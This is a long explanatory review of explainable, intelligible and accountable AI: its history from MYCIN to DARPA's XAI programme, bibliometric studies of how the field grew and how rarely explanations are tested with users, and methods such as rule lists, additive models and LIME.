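# Explainable, accountable and intelligible systems: what research has studied and where its tools fall short

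## What the three terms mean and where the research began

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research on methods for telling people why an AI system produced an output or how the system works. Intelligibility is the degree to which a system lets its users see what information it has, how it got that information and how it is acting on it. Accountability is a relation in which someone must explain and justify conduct to others who can judge it and impose consequences. Researchers began building explanation features into programs in the 1970s, largely so that physicians would accept the programs' advice. Since then, banks, hospitals and public agencies have started using AI systems in decisions about people, and explanations are now also meant to help those who must check such systems and answer for them. How well the available explanations do this is an open question.

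Researchers often use these terms interchangeably. In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband, Buschek and Hussmann (2021) drew on 222 papers and found that researchers shared the broad aim of helping users understand a system but made different assumptions under each term. Researchers studying intelligibility tend to ask why a system did something and what it would do if conditions changed, while those studying accountability ask how fair and controllable it is.

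A program can be explainable without being intelligible or accountable. Suppose a bank's scoring program turns down a loan applicant. The program is explainable because the bank has software that computes how much each item in the application lowered the score, and its letter to the applicant names a high ratio of debt to income. But the loan officer cannot see which records the program used, so nobody notices that it counted a debt the applicant repaid last year. No outside body can question the bank, either.

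Now change the arrangements. The officer's screen lists every record behind the score, where each one came from and what happens next: a refusal letter goes out at five o'clock unless someone stops it. The officer can spot the repaid debt, and the system is intelligible. Yet the score comes out of a network of millions of numerical weights, and nobody can give a reason why these records produced that score. (The boundary is a little soft here, since a strict reading of "how it knows it" would take in the scoring too.)

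Suppose a bank's program shows the loan officer and the applicant only the word "refused", but a financial regulator can summon the bank's managers, demand refusal rates for different groups of applicants, and fine the bank. The bank is then accountable for its lending even though its program is neither explainable nor intelligible. The term "accountable system" is shorthand, since the people who chose the software and run it can owe someone an answer, but the software itself cannot.

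Transparency is a weaker notion than any of these. It means making information about a system available, whether or not anyone understands or uses it. The bank could publish its program's source code without helping the applicant, the officer or the regulator.

### Accountability as a relation between people

The most useful account of accountability for this purpose comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens wanted to find out whether European Union institutions had accountability deficits, and complained that the word had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He therefore defined it narrowly enough that an observer can check it against actual practice.

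The relation needs an actor, who may be an individual official or an organisation. In the loan case, the actor is the bank or the manager who approved the program. It also needs a forum, a specific person or body to whom the actor answers, such as a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The forum need not be the actor's employer. A court, for example, can call a minister to account without having delegated anything to that minister. Finally, the actor must have an obligation to come forward, which may come from law, custom or a voluntary commitment.

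Account-giving then usually runs through several stages. The actor informs the forum about its conduct, providing data on tasks, outcomes or procedures and, particularly after a failure, explanations and justifications. The forum can interrogate the actor and question whether the information is adequate or the conduct legitimate. It may then pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because ombudsmen in many countries have no power to punish but still secure redress, and because a forum may also reward good conduct. A body other than the forum may impose the consequences, as when an audit office exposes waste and parliament puts pressure on the minister. Consequences must be possible, however, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

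Transparency does not meet this test of accountability because it does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a particular forum. Nor does prior consultation, since accountability concerns past conduct. A computed explanation provides material for the informing stage, but a list of the factors that lowered a score does not justify using those factors or entitle anyone to ask a follow-up question.

In *Intelligibility and Accountability* (2001), the essay that gave the field its definition of intelligibility, Bellotti and Edwards used "accountability" differently. They meant that a system that mediates between people, for instance by locating a colleague or sharing notes, should make its users answerable to each other.

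### Who overseers are

An overseer is a person whose job includes checking a system's outputs or conduct and who can correct, override or stop the system. Clinicians act as overseers when they review a program's reading of a scan, and caseworkers do so when they decide whether to follow a risk score. Engineers test and repair systems, auditors examine them from outside, and regulators decide whether an organisation may keep using them.

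Overseers are in a different position from both ordinary users and the people affected by a decision. A person choosing a film from a list of suggestions can ignore the advice, and suffers the consequences if it is bad. A loan applicant faces serious consequences but sees only one case, from outside, and can change the outcome only by complaining. Overseers see many cases, have the authority to intervene, and answer for decisions whose consequences fall on other people. In Bovens's terms, an auditor works for a forum, while a clinician or caseworker is usually an actor, who may later have to justify following or overruling the program to a supervisor or court.

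People in these roles need different things from an explanation. In the 2021 slide presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Matt Turek of the US defence research agency DARPA distinguished three groups: developers, who use explanations to find faults and refine a system; end users, who need help with a decision and grounds for defending it; and regulators, who need to know whether patterns of decisions are defensible and meet the rules. The earliest explanation facilities mainly served the person operating the system.

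### From rule traces to deep learning

Researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. The program stored medical knowledge as if-then rules acquired from experts. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and prompted the physician for facts it could not infer. The physician could reply to a question by typing WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, first published in 1977 by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a sample consultation in which the physician is asked whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. Typing WHY displays the rule that MYCIN is applying. The program has already established the organism's shape, staining and need for oxygen, so if the infection began outside hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, that the organism belongs to a particular family of bacteria.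 Typing WHY again shows the goal that this rule serves, and typing HOW shows the rules or answers that established an earlier fact.

MYCIN did this in a fairly simple way. It stored each goal and each rule it tried in a tree, and it turned rules into English using templates for the 60 basic functions that made up the rules. Because the text came from the rules the program had run, the explanation described steps the program had actually taken.

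William Clancey learned what such a trace omits when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. Under one rule, the program does not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. As Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, the rule does not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens permanent teeth. A student who knows only the rule cannot judge when a doctor might reasonably break it. The trace also left the order of questions unexplained. MYCIN considered meningitis before asking whether the infection was bacterial because the author of a rule had arranged its clauses that way. It tried competing rules in the order in which people had entered them, so sometimes the only reason it asked one question before another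 was a rule's number.

Experts could not always supply the missing reasons either. Clancey reports that physicians often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. A decade later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey took a more modest view of rule explanations in general, writing that they help later readers see why someone wrote a rule and improve it, but do not prove the rule correct.

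William Swartout reached much the same conclusion at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in excess. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) describes informal trials in 1979 in which medical students and fellows ran the program and asked questions aloud. Some asked how it had calculated a figure, which a trace could show. One asked why the program was recommending a temporary reduction in the dose, and Swartout had to explain himself that the patient was facing surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could print that it had set a reduction factor to 0.75 because the patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium was dangerous. The programmer had used that fact to write the code, but the code didn't need it to run. Swartout compared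 this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder.

Swartout's remedy was XPLAIN, a program that wrote the dosing program. It started from medical facts and general principles, such as giving less of a drug to a patient whose condition makes its harmful effects worse. It broke the goal of administering digitalis into smaller and smaller goals, and kept the tree of goals as a record of the reason for each step. XPLAIN covered only three risk factors, and it relied on someone writing down the causal knowledge beforehand, which does not happen with systems trained on data.

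There was demand for explanations. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review written for DARPA, cites a ranking of 15 desirable abilities for medical advice programs. Explaining decisions to physicians ranked first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth. The review also cites several researchers who blamed the poor uptake of early expert systems on users' inability to follow the reasoning. MYCIN's main obstacles, however, were practical. Staff had to enter patient data by hand, the wards had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

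The anthropologist Lucy Suchman raised a different objection in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a thesis published by Xerox. She studied people using a large photocopier with a computer-based "expert help system". The designers had assumed that what people do reflects a plan in their heads, so the system could help them by recognising the plan. Suchman argued that people mostly respond to circumstances as they arise. Plans are vague in advance, and when people reconstruct them afterwards they leave out the improvising. The design was workable because the photocopier did not respond to its users' particular circumstances, but this was also its basic limitation.

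Suchman's argument has two implications for explanation. Help that assumes a standard course of action will fail users who depart from it. Also, an orderly account given after an action, even a sincere one, may not accurately describe what produced it. Suchman was writing about people, but researchers now face a similar problem with stated reasoning, the text in which a language model sets out steps toward its answer.

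By 2001 researchers had the same worry about buildings and devices that sense their surroundings and act on what they infer. Bellotti and Edwards used the household thermostat as an example of a system people can understand. It displays the temperature it is trying to reach, so a person in a sweltering room can work out that the air conditioner has failed. If the display were hidden, the machine might work just as well, but the occupant could no longer tell a fault from a bad setting. They objected to a proposed software design that kept applications separate from the components that sense and infer, because an application built that way has no inferences of its own to show. They proposed that systems should show users what the system can currently do and what it has understood, give feedback, disclose identities and actions, and leave users in control. They argue from examples and report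 no test of whether following these principles helps anyone.

Recommender systems, which suggest films or goods, prompted further interest in explanation in the 2000s, as Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) note in their map of the literature, *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*. The typical question was why an item was at the top of the list, and the stakes were low. Research on explanation otherwise declined along with expert systems for roughly two decades from the early 1990s, a period Mueller and colleagues call an "Explainability Winter".

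Interest in explanation returned with deep learning, in which software adjusts the numerical weights of a many-layered network until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes the rules, so there are none to translate into English. Mueller and colleagues concluded that builders of these systems might struggle to produce even the kind of explanation that researchers judged inadequate in the early 1980s.

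DARPA planned its XAI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) defines an explainable system as one that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. A list of reasons for one output meets only the first of those requirements. Eleven teams built systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. Some modified deep networks so that they learned more explainable features. Others used models with a more readable structure, or experimented on a finished model from outside to infer a simpler approximation of it. The programme was based on a belief that the most accurate methods tend to be the least explainable. Gunning and Aha illustrated this belief with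 a graph they called notional, which shows an expected pattern rather than measurements.

The programme's user studies enrolled 12,700 people, about 10,800 of them in unsupervised studies of the kind researchers run on online work platforms. Turek reported that participants preferred systems that gave explanations, that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were also more helpful when the AI was wrong, the case an overseer cares about most. But the presentation gives no effect sizes for these findings, and most participants were in a very different position from a clinician or an auditor.

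### Kinds of explanation and kinds of reliance

DARPA's strategies distinguish between interpretable models and post-hoc explanations, a distinction later work also uses. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read directly. If a lender decides by five short rules, the rules are the explanation. A post-hoc explanation is one that software computes after training, for a model that nobody can read. One type is a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed ("debt counted most against you"). Another is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change that would have altered the outcome ("with 2,000 less in debt you would have had the loan"). An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. Even when people can read a rule, they may not learn the reason for it, as with MYCIN's tetracycline rule.

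Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the model's general behaviour. MYCIN offered some of each. WHY and HOW dealt with the current patient, while a separate facility answered general questions, such as how the program decides that an organism might be streptococcus. A caseworker with a single file needs a local explanation first. An auditor who has only local explanations could read hundreds of refusals that each look sensible without noticing that the model rejects nearly everyone from one district.

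Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did, and a convincing explanation can still be unfaithful. Swartout had already identified one way this happens. Some early programs displayed stored English sentences about what each part of the code was doing, but programmers could change the code and the sentences independently, so nothing guaranteed that they matched. Mueller and colleagues warn of justifications meant to win acceptance, such as an assurance that the best physicians in the country supplied a system's knowledge. Such an assurance may be true, but it doesn't help the user see where the system fails. In the loan case, a letter that cites a short credit history when the applicant's postcode drove the score is dangerous because both the applicant and the officer will probably believe it.

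Even with a faithful explanation, an overseer still has to judge whether a system's output is right, which is different from predicting what the output will be. In one DARPA study, radiologists saw example cases that explained a program's verdicts on collapsed lungs. Turek reported that they could predict the program's verdict better than they could identify the condition.

The last distinction concerns what people do with a system's output. Overreliance is accepting an output when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance is accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Trust is an attitude, and more of it can lead people to accept more right outputs but also more wrong ones. Suppose a program makes recommendations on 100 loan applications, 90 of them right and 10 wrong, and an officer follows or reverses each one. Without explanations, the officer follows 80 of the right recommendations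 and reverses 5 of the wrong ones, so 85 decisions are correct. With explanations, the officer finds the program persuasive and follows it every time. Correct decisions rise to 90, but all 10 of the program's errors now reach applicants, up from 5. An experiment that measured only the officer's accuracy would show an improvement and miss the increase in overreliance.

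## What surveys of the literature show about the field's growth

Surveys of the literature show how fast research on explanation has grown and whether the people who invent explanation methods draw on research on users. They also give some idea of how often researchers test explanations on the people meant to use them. Only such tests can show, for example, whether an explanation makes loan officers more careful or merely more compliant.

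### A map of the field in 2018

Abdul and colleagues, computer scientists in Singapore and Denmark, wanted to know which research communities worked on explanation and whether they used each other's results. The literature was too large to read, so they mainly analyzed who cited whom.

They began with 104 papers they already considered formative. They added 261 more by searching Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for terms such as "interpretable", "black box", "scrutable" and "counterfactuals". Some of these 365 papers used the same vocabulary for unrelated subjects. In computer networking, for instance, "location transparency" means that a user need not know which machine holds a file. The team removed such papers, searched again for expected topics that were missing, and ended up with 289 core papers. They then used Google Scholar to find the 12,412 papers that cite them.

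Software mapped these papers, placing two core papers close together if many later papers cite both and far apart if few do. For example, an expert-systems paper and a recommender-systems paper end up close together if papers about smart homes regularly cite both. The team marked off 28 clusters by eye and grouped them into nine communities. As a check, they ran an algorithm that splits a network into densely connected groups. It produced 33 clusters, and the five extra ones were subdivisions of the team's own. Some papers the team had added on a hunch, including work on animation and on how people learn complicated software, ended up far from the centre of the map, which suggests that the method did not simply reproduce the team's expectations.

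Citations show that two bodies of work are connected but not what connects them, so the team also analysed the text. They used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a list of words with different probabilities. A researcher chooses the number of topics, and the software finds groups of words that often appear in the same documents. One group might contain "bias", "discrimination" and "law". The software doesn't name the groups, so the team read the top 30 words in each and agreed on a label. They did this for the abstracts of 6,597 citing papers and for 10,891 paragraphs that cited a core paper, and labelled the core abstracts by hand. They then linked topics that often occurred together.

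The largest and most central group of papers dealt with recommender systems, smart homes and other devices that sense their surroundings. Its researchers drew on expert systems and emphasized testing their designs with users. Newer work on interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness was developing mostly on its own. It had few links to the expert-systems research of the 1970s and 1980s, although methods from the mid-2000s for explaining classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) still had such links. Abdul and colleagues suggested that the old methods might be obsolete, that the newer researchers might be working on different problems, or that they had neglected the earlier research. Neglect seems at least part of the answer, since a modern model that is simple enough to read can still leave out the reasons for its rules, as the expert system MYCIN did.

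The machine-learning work also showed little influence from cognitive psychology, which studies how people understand and judge explanations. Researchers mostly tested their methods on standard datasets and seldom on real users. Most of their explanations were static, meaning that the program gave one fixed message and the user could not ask anything further. In that respect they offered less than MYCIN, whose users could keep typing WHY. Human-computer interaction research had a similar gap, since its work on interaction design also lay far from psychology on the map.

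Abdul and colleagues also saw a change in the field's purpose. Researchers working on smart devices and interpretable models had mostly wanted to win individual users' trust, while those working on fairness wanted institutions to answer to society for what their algorithms did. These aims call for different kinds of explanation, since a message that reassures one applicant does little to help a regulator hold a bank to account.

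The team named several weaknesses in their method. Picking core papers by hand may have introduced bias, and they had not yet covered theories of explanation from philosophy and the social sciences. They filtered out rarer subjects, such as explaining smart thermostats, to keep the topic diagrams readable. They also assumed that a paragraph citing a paper is about that paper, although authors often cite in passing. Co-citations also take years to build up, and much of the machine-learning work was only a year or two old when the team drew the map, so it probably looked more isolated than it was. The finding about real users has weaker evidence than the others because it came from topic labels, a reading of sample papers and the team's own expertise. The team did not count how many papers included a test.

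### How fast the field has grown

The field has grown rapidly since then. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, another large database, for "explainable artificial intelligence" and found two publications from 2017 and 1,963 from 2024. Matos, Lousã and Morais (2025), in *Security and Privacy in Explainable AI*, counted only explainable AI papers in The Lens database that also mention security or privacy, but their data extend to 2025.

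| Year | Kowalska and Kwaśnicka: "explainable artificial intelligence", Web of Science | Matos and colleagues: XAI with security or privacy, The Lens |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2 | 23 |
| 2018 | 22 | 73 |
| 2022 | 934 | 939 |
| 2023 | 1,274 | 995 |
| 2024 | 1,963 | 1,530 |
| 2025 | no full-year count | 3,367 |

The Lens search also accepted phrases such as "interpretable machine learning", which is one reason its totals are so high for a narrower subject. Matos and colleagues filtered the papers automatically and did not check them by hand, so the doubling in 2025 suggests that growth has continued but is not a precise rate. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's figures give a rise of 54% from 2023 to 2024. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, cite a separate study of 13,961 Web of Science records that put the rise at about 62%.

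Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because publishing on AI as a whole has grown at a rate few fields have matched. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) reports that five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, which works out at growth of about 26% a year. Publications on explainable AI in Web of Science grew by about 45% a year between 2022 and 2024. The comparison is rough, since the periods and the types of publication differ, but it suggests that explanation has been taking up a larger share of AI research.

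These counts start misleadingly low, however, because the name was new. One search found two publications from 2017, but by early 2018 Abdul and colleagues had already found 289 core papers on explanation, most of which would not have used the name. Some of the later growth must therefore come from researchers applying a fashionable label to work they might have done anyway.

Much of the newer work applies existing methods to new subjects. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) analysed 3,488 journal articles from 2017 to 2025 that had "explainable AI" or an equivalent in the title. Many of the topics they found were applications, such as brain tumours, plant diseases, remote sensing and financial fraud. Articles on these applications tend to cite the same few technical papers. They add to the number of publications without introducing a new explanation method. For example,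 a researcher might train a network to recognise diseased leaves, run a standard explanation program on it, and publish the resulting heat maps.

### Whether the communities have joined

Researchers show clear signs of having tried to close the gaps of 2018. Since 2021 they have held workshops on "human-centred" XAI at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The first two drew more than 220 participants and over 110 submissions, and a third followed in 2023. The organisers argued that it matters who opens the black box and why, as well as how. They invited speakers from both sides of the divide, including Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist who studies explanation.

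Publications on human-centered explainable AI have grown more slowly than the field as a whole. For *Investigating Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Suffian, Stepin and colleagues searched four databases in May 2023 and found only 327 records. They kept 63 papers and added 12 from reference lists and colleagues' suggestions. Five of the 75 dated from 2018. Numbers rose steadily from 2020 and sharply in 2022, but without the exponential growth that others had reported for explainable AI as a whole. The search could find only papers that used particular terms, so the true number is higher, though probably still a small fraction of the field.

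Explanations have changed less than the discussion about them. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles that report user studies. Drawing on earlier reviews, it reports that static explanations are still the most common, although more researchers are trying interactive ones that let a user filter, compare or ask what would happen if an input changed.

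The best recent evidence on who uses whose work comes from Aria and colleagues, who grouped their articles first by the works they cite and then by their keywords, and checked which citation groups were linked to which topics. The largest of the 22 citation groups, with 475 articles, draws on both surveys of XAI and social-science research on explanation, two literatures that were far apart in 2018 but are now connected. However, this group had a stable link to only one topic, explainability itself. Groups that cite technical papers were linked to a much wider range of topics. One, built around Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, had stable links to work on brain tumours and plant diseases. Aria and colleagues concluded that methods from a few technical sources spread into applications, while the conceptual literature stays within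 its own topics.

That conclusion needs some caution because only 20 of the 50 links between citation groups and topics held at every setting they tried, and their collection leaves out conference papers, where both machine-learning and human-computer interaction researchers publish much of their work. Still, Shrinivasa and colleagues found a similar pattern using a different method. They mapped the keywords of 1,521 documents and found that technical, applied and human-centred research grew in parallel, with the technical and applied work moving closer together.

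Research on what makes explanations useful is now easy to find, but the evidence suggests that most people who write explanation programs don't use it. In 2017 Tim Miller and two colleagues published a paper urging explainable AI (XAI) researchers to learn from the social sciences. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, looked for citations of it in 253 XAI papers whose abstracts mentioned human testing. Eleven papers cited it, and only six of those had tested anything on people. Citations of Miller's paper have risen from about 15 between 2018 and 2019 to about 100 between 2023 and 2024, which is still few for a field that produces thousands of papers a year.

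### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh and colleagues counted what Abdul's team had estimated by reading. Over three months, they worked with a professional librarian to search titles and abstracts in Scopus for terms such as "explainable AI", "interpretable machine learning" and "XAI". The search returned 18,254 papers, including preprints. A second search narrowed these to 253 that seemed to mention tests with people. Three researchers scored each one. They set aside 16 as off topic, found no human evaluation in 109, and found one in the remaining 128. Those 128 are 0.7% of the 18,254 papers, and the paper's title is based on that figure.

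Some of the 109 papers justified not testing by saying that the method was explainable by design, or that its output had been compared with labels people had supplied earlier. Suh and colleagues did not accept these as evidence. They argued that nobody knows whether an explanation has worked until someone confirms that the recipient understood it. That seems right for any explanation meant for an overseer, since a clinician can misread a short, plainly worded reason as easily as a long one.

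The 0.7% figure is nevertheless much too low. To pass the second search, a title or abstract had to contain "human", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The phrase "user study", probably the most common name for this kind of research, did not count because "study" was not on the list. Neither did phrases such as "we interviewed twelve radiologists" or "participants made fewer errors". Suh and colleagues never looked at the roughly 18,000 papers that failed the filter, and the calculation counts all of them as having no human study. So, barring scoring mistakes, the collection contains at least 128 human studies. Reading a random sample of a few hundred of the 18,254 papers would have given a much better estimate.

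*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) can be used to estimate how far off Suh and colleagues' count is. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues searched five databases in May 2024 with a broader set of terms, which did include "user-study", and screened the titles and abstracts of 8,226 papers from all fields. Of these, 1,346 looked like user studies of explainable systems. They then read the 274 that concerned healthcare and found that 84 contained no user study. If the other fields had a similar proportion of false alarms, the 1,346 papers would include more than 900 real user studies, about seven times as many as Suh and colleagues found and about 5% of 18,254 papers. This is only a rough guide, because the two searches covered different databases and defined the field differently. But it fits Suh and colleagues'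 own concession that if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the rate would still be only 7%.

Reviewers who read whole papers have reported higher rates of user evaluation. Suh and colleagues report that Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2023) examined 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found evaluations with users in about one in five. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked plausible. Wells and Bednarz found user tests in eight of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, but Miller's team found none in the 23 papers from a 2017 workshop.

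These rates differ partly because they cover different sets of papers. The papers Nauta's team examined had passed review at selective conferences, where reviewers may well ask for an evaluation. Suh's 18,254 include every application paper that mentions XAI in its abstract, as well as essays and policy papers about transparent AI. Together, the rates suggest that researchers test explanations on people in about a fifth of papers at the top conferences and perhaps one in twenty across the wider XAI literature, so most explanations are published without anyone checking that they help a reader.

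Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 studies with human participants, 13 did not report how many people took part. Others used students instead of the pilots or doctors the explanation was meant for, or relied on two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse alternative, such as one with grammatical mistakes.

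Healthcare studies do better, at least in their choice of participants. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues kept 82 studies for their final review after removing, among others, 39 papers that never evaluated the explanation itself and 18 that had used unsuitable participants, such as lay people judging breast cancer predictions. Because they selected only papers that had tested explanations with users, their count doesn't show how common such testing is. In 75 of the 82 studies, participants had medical training, so the people judging the explanations resembled those who would use them. The groups were small, however, averaging 34.5 people. About half of the purely quantitative studies had 16 or fewer participants, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

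Fifty of the 82 studies in the review were about supporting decisions on a patient or similar case. Only one was about auditing. In that study, health experts inspected a model and could remove parts that assigned risk in a questionable way. Research on explanations for clinicians is thin, and the sample contains even less on explanations for people who check a whole system.

### What counting papers leaves out

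An overseer has to deal with a method, and counting papers can understate how much testing that method has had. SHAP, a widely used program for computing feature attributions, appears in 17 of the 82 healthcare studies. A paper that runs SHAP on crop data without testing it on people is counted as untested, even though other researchers have tried SHAP with doctors. Many papers could therefore lack a test even if the most popular methods have been tested often. That would somewhat reassure a hospital, but it would reassure an agricultural inspector less, because doctors' reactions to a chart of clinical measurements are poor evidence of how an inspector would react to one about soil.

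Some papers don't need such a test because the user of the explanation can check the result directly. For example, an engineer may use an explanation to find a fault in a program, and a physicist may use one to look for a pattern in data. Suh and colleagues accept this exception for scientific discovery but believe, without having counted them, that such papers are a small minority.

Databases also miss research that never appears in journals or proceedings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found only 23 publications from 2024 in Web of Science under "mechanistic interpretability", the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a neural network compute. They point out that researchers in this area publish much of their work on blogs and forums, and that others do similar work under different names.

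Finally, a tally of human studies leaves out their results. In Suh and colleagues' scoring, an experiment gets a 1 whether explanations helped people catch a program's errors or led them to accept more of those errors.

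## What kinds of explanation have been proposed and how each is computed

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni et al., 2018) reviewed 226 papers and sorted explanations by the questions they answer. A loan officer with a refused application, for example, might want to know why the score was low, why the program did not approve the loan, what would happen if the debt were smaller, what the applicant could change, or how the bank treated similar people. The survey also included the question of how the model works as a whole. Earlier work on explanations for context-aware phone applications used a similar list that also covered what information the system had and how certain it was. Those two questions matter a great deal to an overseer, and most newer methods do not address them.

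*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pairs the questions with the methods researchers most often use to support decisions. The table follows both classifications and adds invented answers from the bank's loan program.

| Question | Usual method | A possible answer about the loan |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model work? | Interpretable model | "Anyone with a missed payment and debts over 10,000 is refused" |
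| Why this result? | Feature attribution | "The missed payment lowered the score most" |
| Why not the other result? | Feature attribution or counterfactual | "The debt was too high for approval" |
| What if an input changed? | Running the model again | "With debts of 10,000, the score would be 0.29" |
| How could the result change? | Counterfactual | "With debts of 5,000, you would have had the loan" |
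| What similar cases exist? | Example-based explanation | "These five past applicants had similar records" |

What-if questions are the simplest to answer, because the user only has to change an input and run the model again. But the user must guess which changes are worth trying, which is hard when a model has dozens of inputs.

### Models that people can read

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) describes CORELS, a program that learns such lists from data. From records of criminal defendants, CORELS produced a three-line list to predict who would reoffend within two years. The list predicts that defendants will reoffend if they have more than three prior convictions, or if they are under 25 and have two or three. It predicts that everyone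 else will not. Lists that could also use the defendant's sex were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

error rate + λ × number of rules

where λ is a penalty that the researcher chooses. For the three-line list λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to remove more than half a percentage point of error to earn its place. The program searches systematically and discards whole families of lists once it can show that none of them beats the best one so far. When it finishes, it has proved that no list built from the same conditions does better on the same data. It found the identical list in each of ten overlapping samples.

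Anyone can see exactly what this model does. But the list doesn't explain why the threshold is three convictions, and it is "optimal" only with respect to the formula and the data. It also doesn't show whether the records are accurate or whether the prediction is a fair basis for sentencing.

An additive model allows for finer gradations. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the general form:

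g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, such as the probability that a patient dies, and β₀ is a starting value. Each f is a curve that converts one feature, such as age, into an amount to add or subtract. The function g puts the expected outcome on a suitable scale. For yes-or-no outcomes, this is usually the logarithm of the odds, so the amounts do not translate directly into percentage points. Because each curve depends on a single feature, an auditor can inspect the whole model as a set of graphs. Researchers usually shift each curve so that it averages zero across the population. A negative amount then means that the feature makes the outcome less likely for this patient than it does on average.

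The explainable boosting machine, a version now in wide use, builds each curve from many small decision trees. It also adds terms for a few pairs of features, and each of these terms is shown as a coloured grid. A pair term lets the model treat a large debt differently for people with high and low incomes.

*The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes an additive model that Caruana and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia. In the model, a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively and more of them survived. The pattern was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have endangered the patients who most needed care. A doctor who sees the asthma term can set it to zero, or the developers can add a feature that accounts for the difference in treatment and retrain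 the model.

This is close to what an overseer needs, since the fault was visible and someone could correct it. But the graph showed only that asthma lowered the score, and it took a person with medical knowledge to recognise that as dangerous. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026), which applies explainable boosting machines to wind farms, likewise warns that a model's explanations may not make sense given what an expert knows. An additive model with thousands of curves is also too large for anyone to take in, however simple each curve is.

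### A simple model fitted around one case

Many organisations use models that nobody can read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) that works on any model, because it only needs to run the model and record the outputs. It relies on the fact that a complicated curve often looks nearly straight if one examines a small enough piece of it. LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

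L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the original model, and π weights cases more heavily the closer they are to the one being examined. L measures how badly g matches f near that case, and Ω penalises complexity. Without Ω, the best match could be as unreadable as the original.

To explain why a model classified an email as spam, for example, LIME makes thousands of copies of the email, deletes a random selection of words from each, and runs the model on every copy. It weights each copy by exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original email and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. It then selects a small number of words, perhaps ten, and fits a linear model that predicts the spam score from which of those words are present. The fitted coefficients minimise the weighted sum of squared differences between the two models' scores. A large positive coefficient for "prize"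 means that copies containing the word tended to get higher spam scores. For images, LIME greys out patches instead of deleting words.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program classified 94% of the test posts correctly, but the explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The high score therefore came partly from header words that happened to match the groups in this dataset, and the program did far worse on ordinary web pages about the two subjects.

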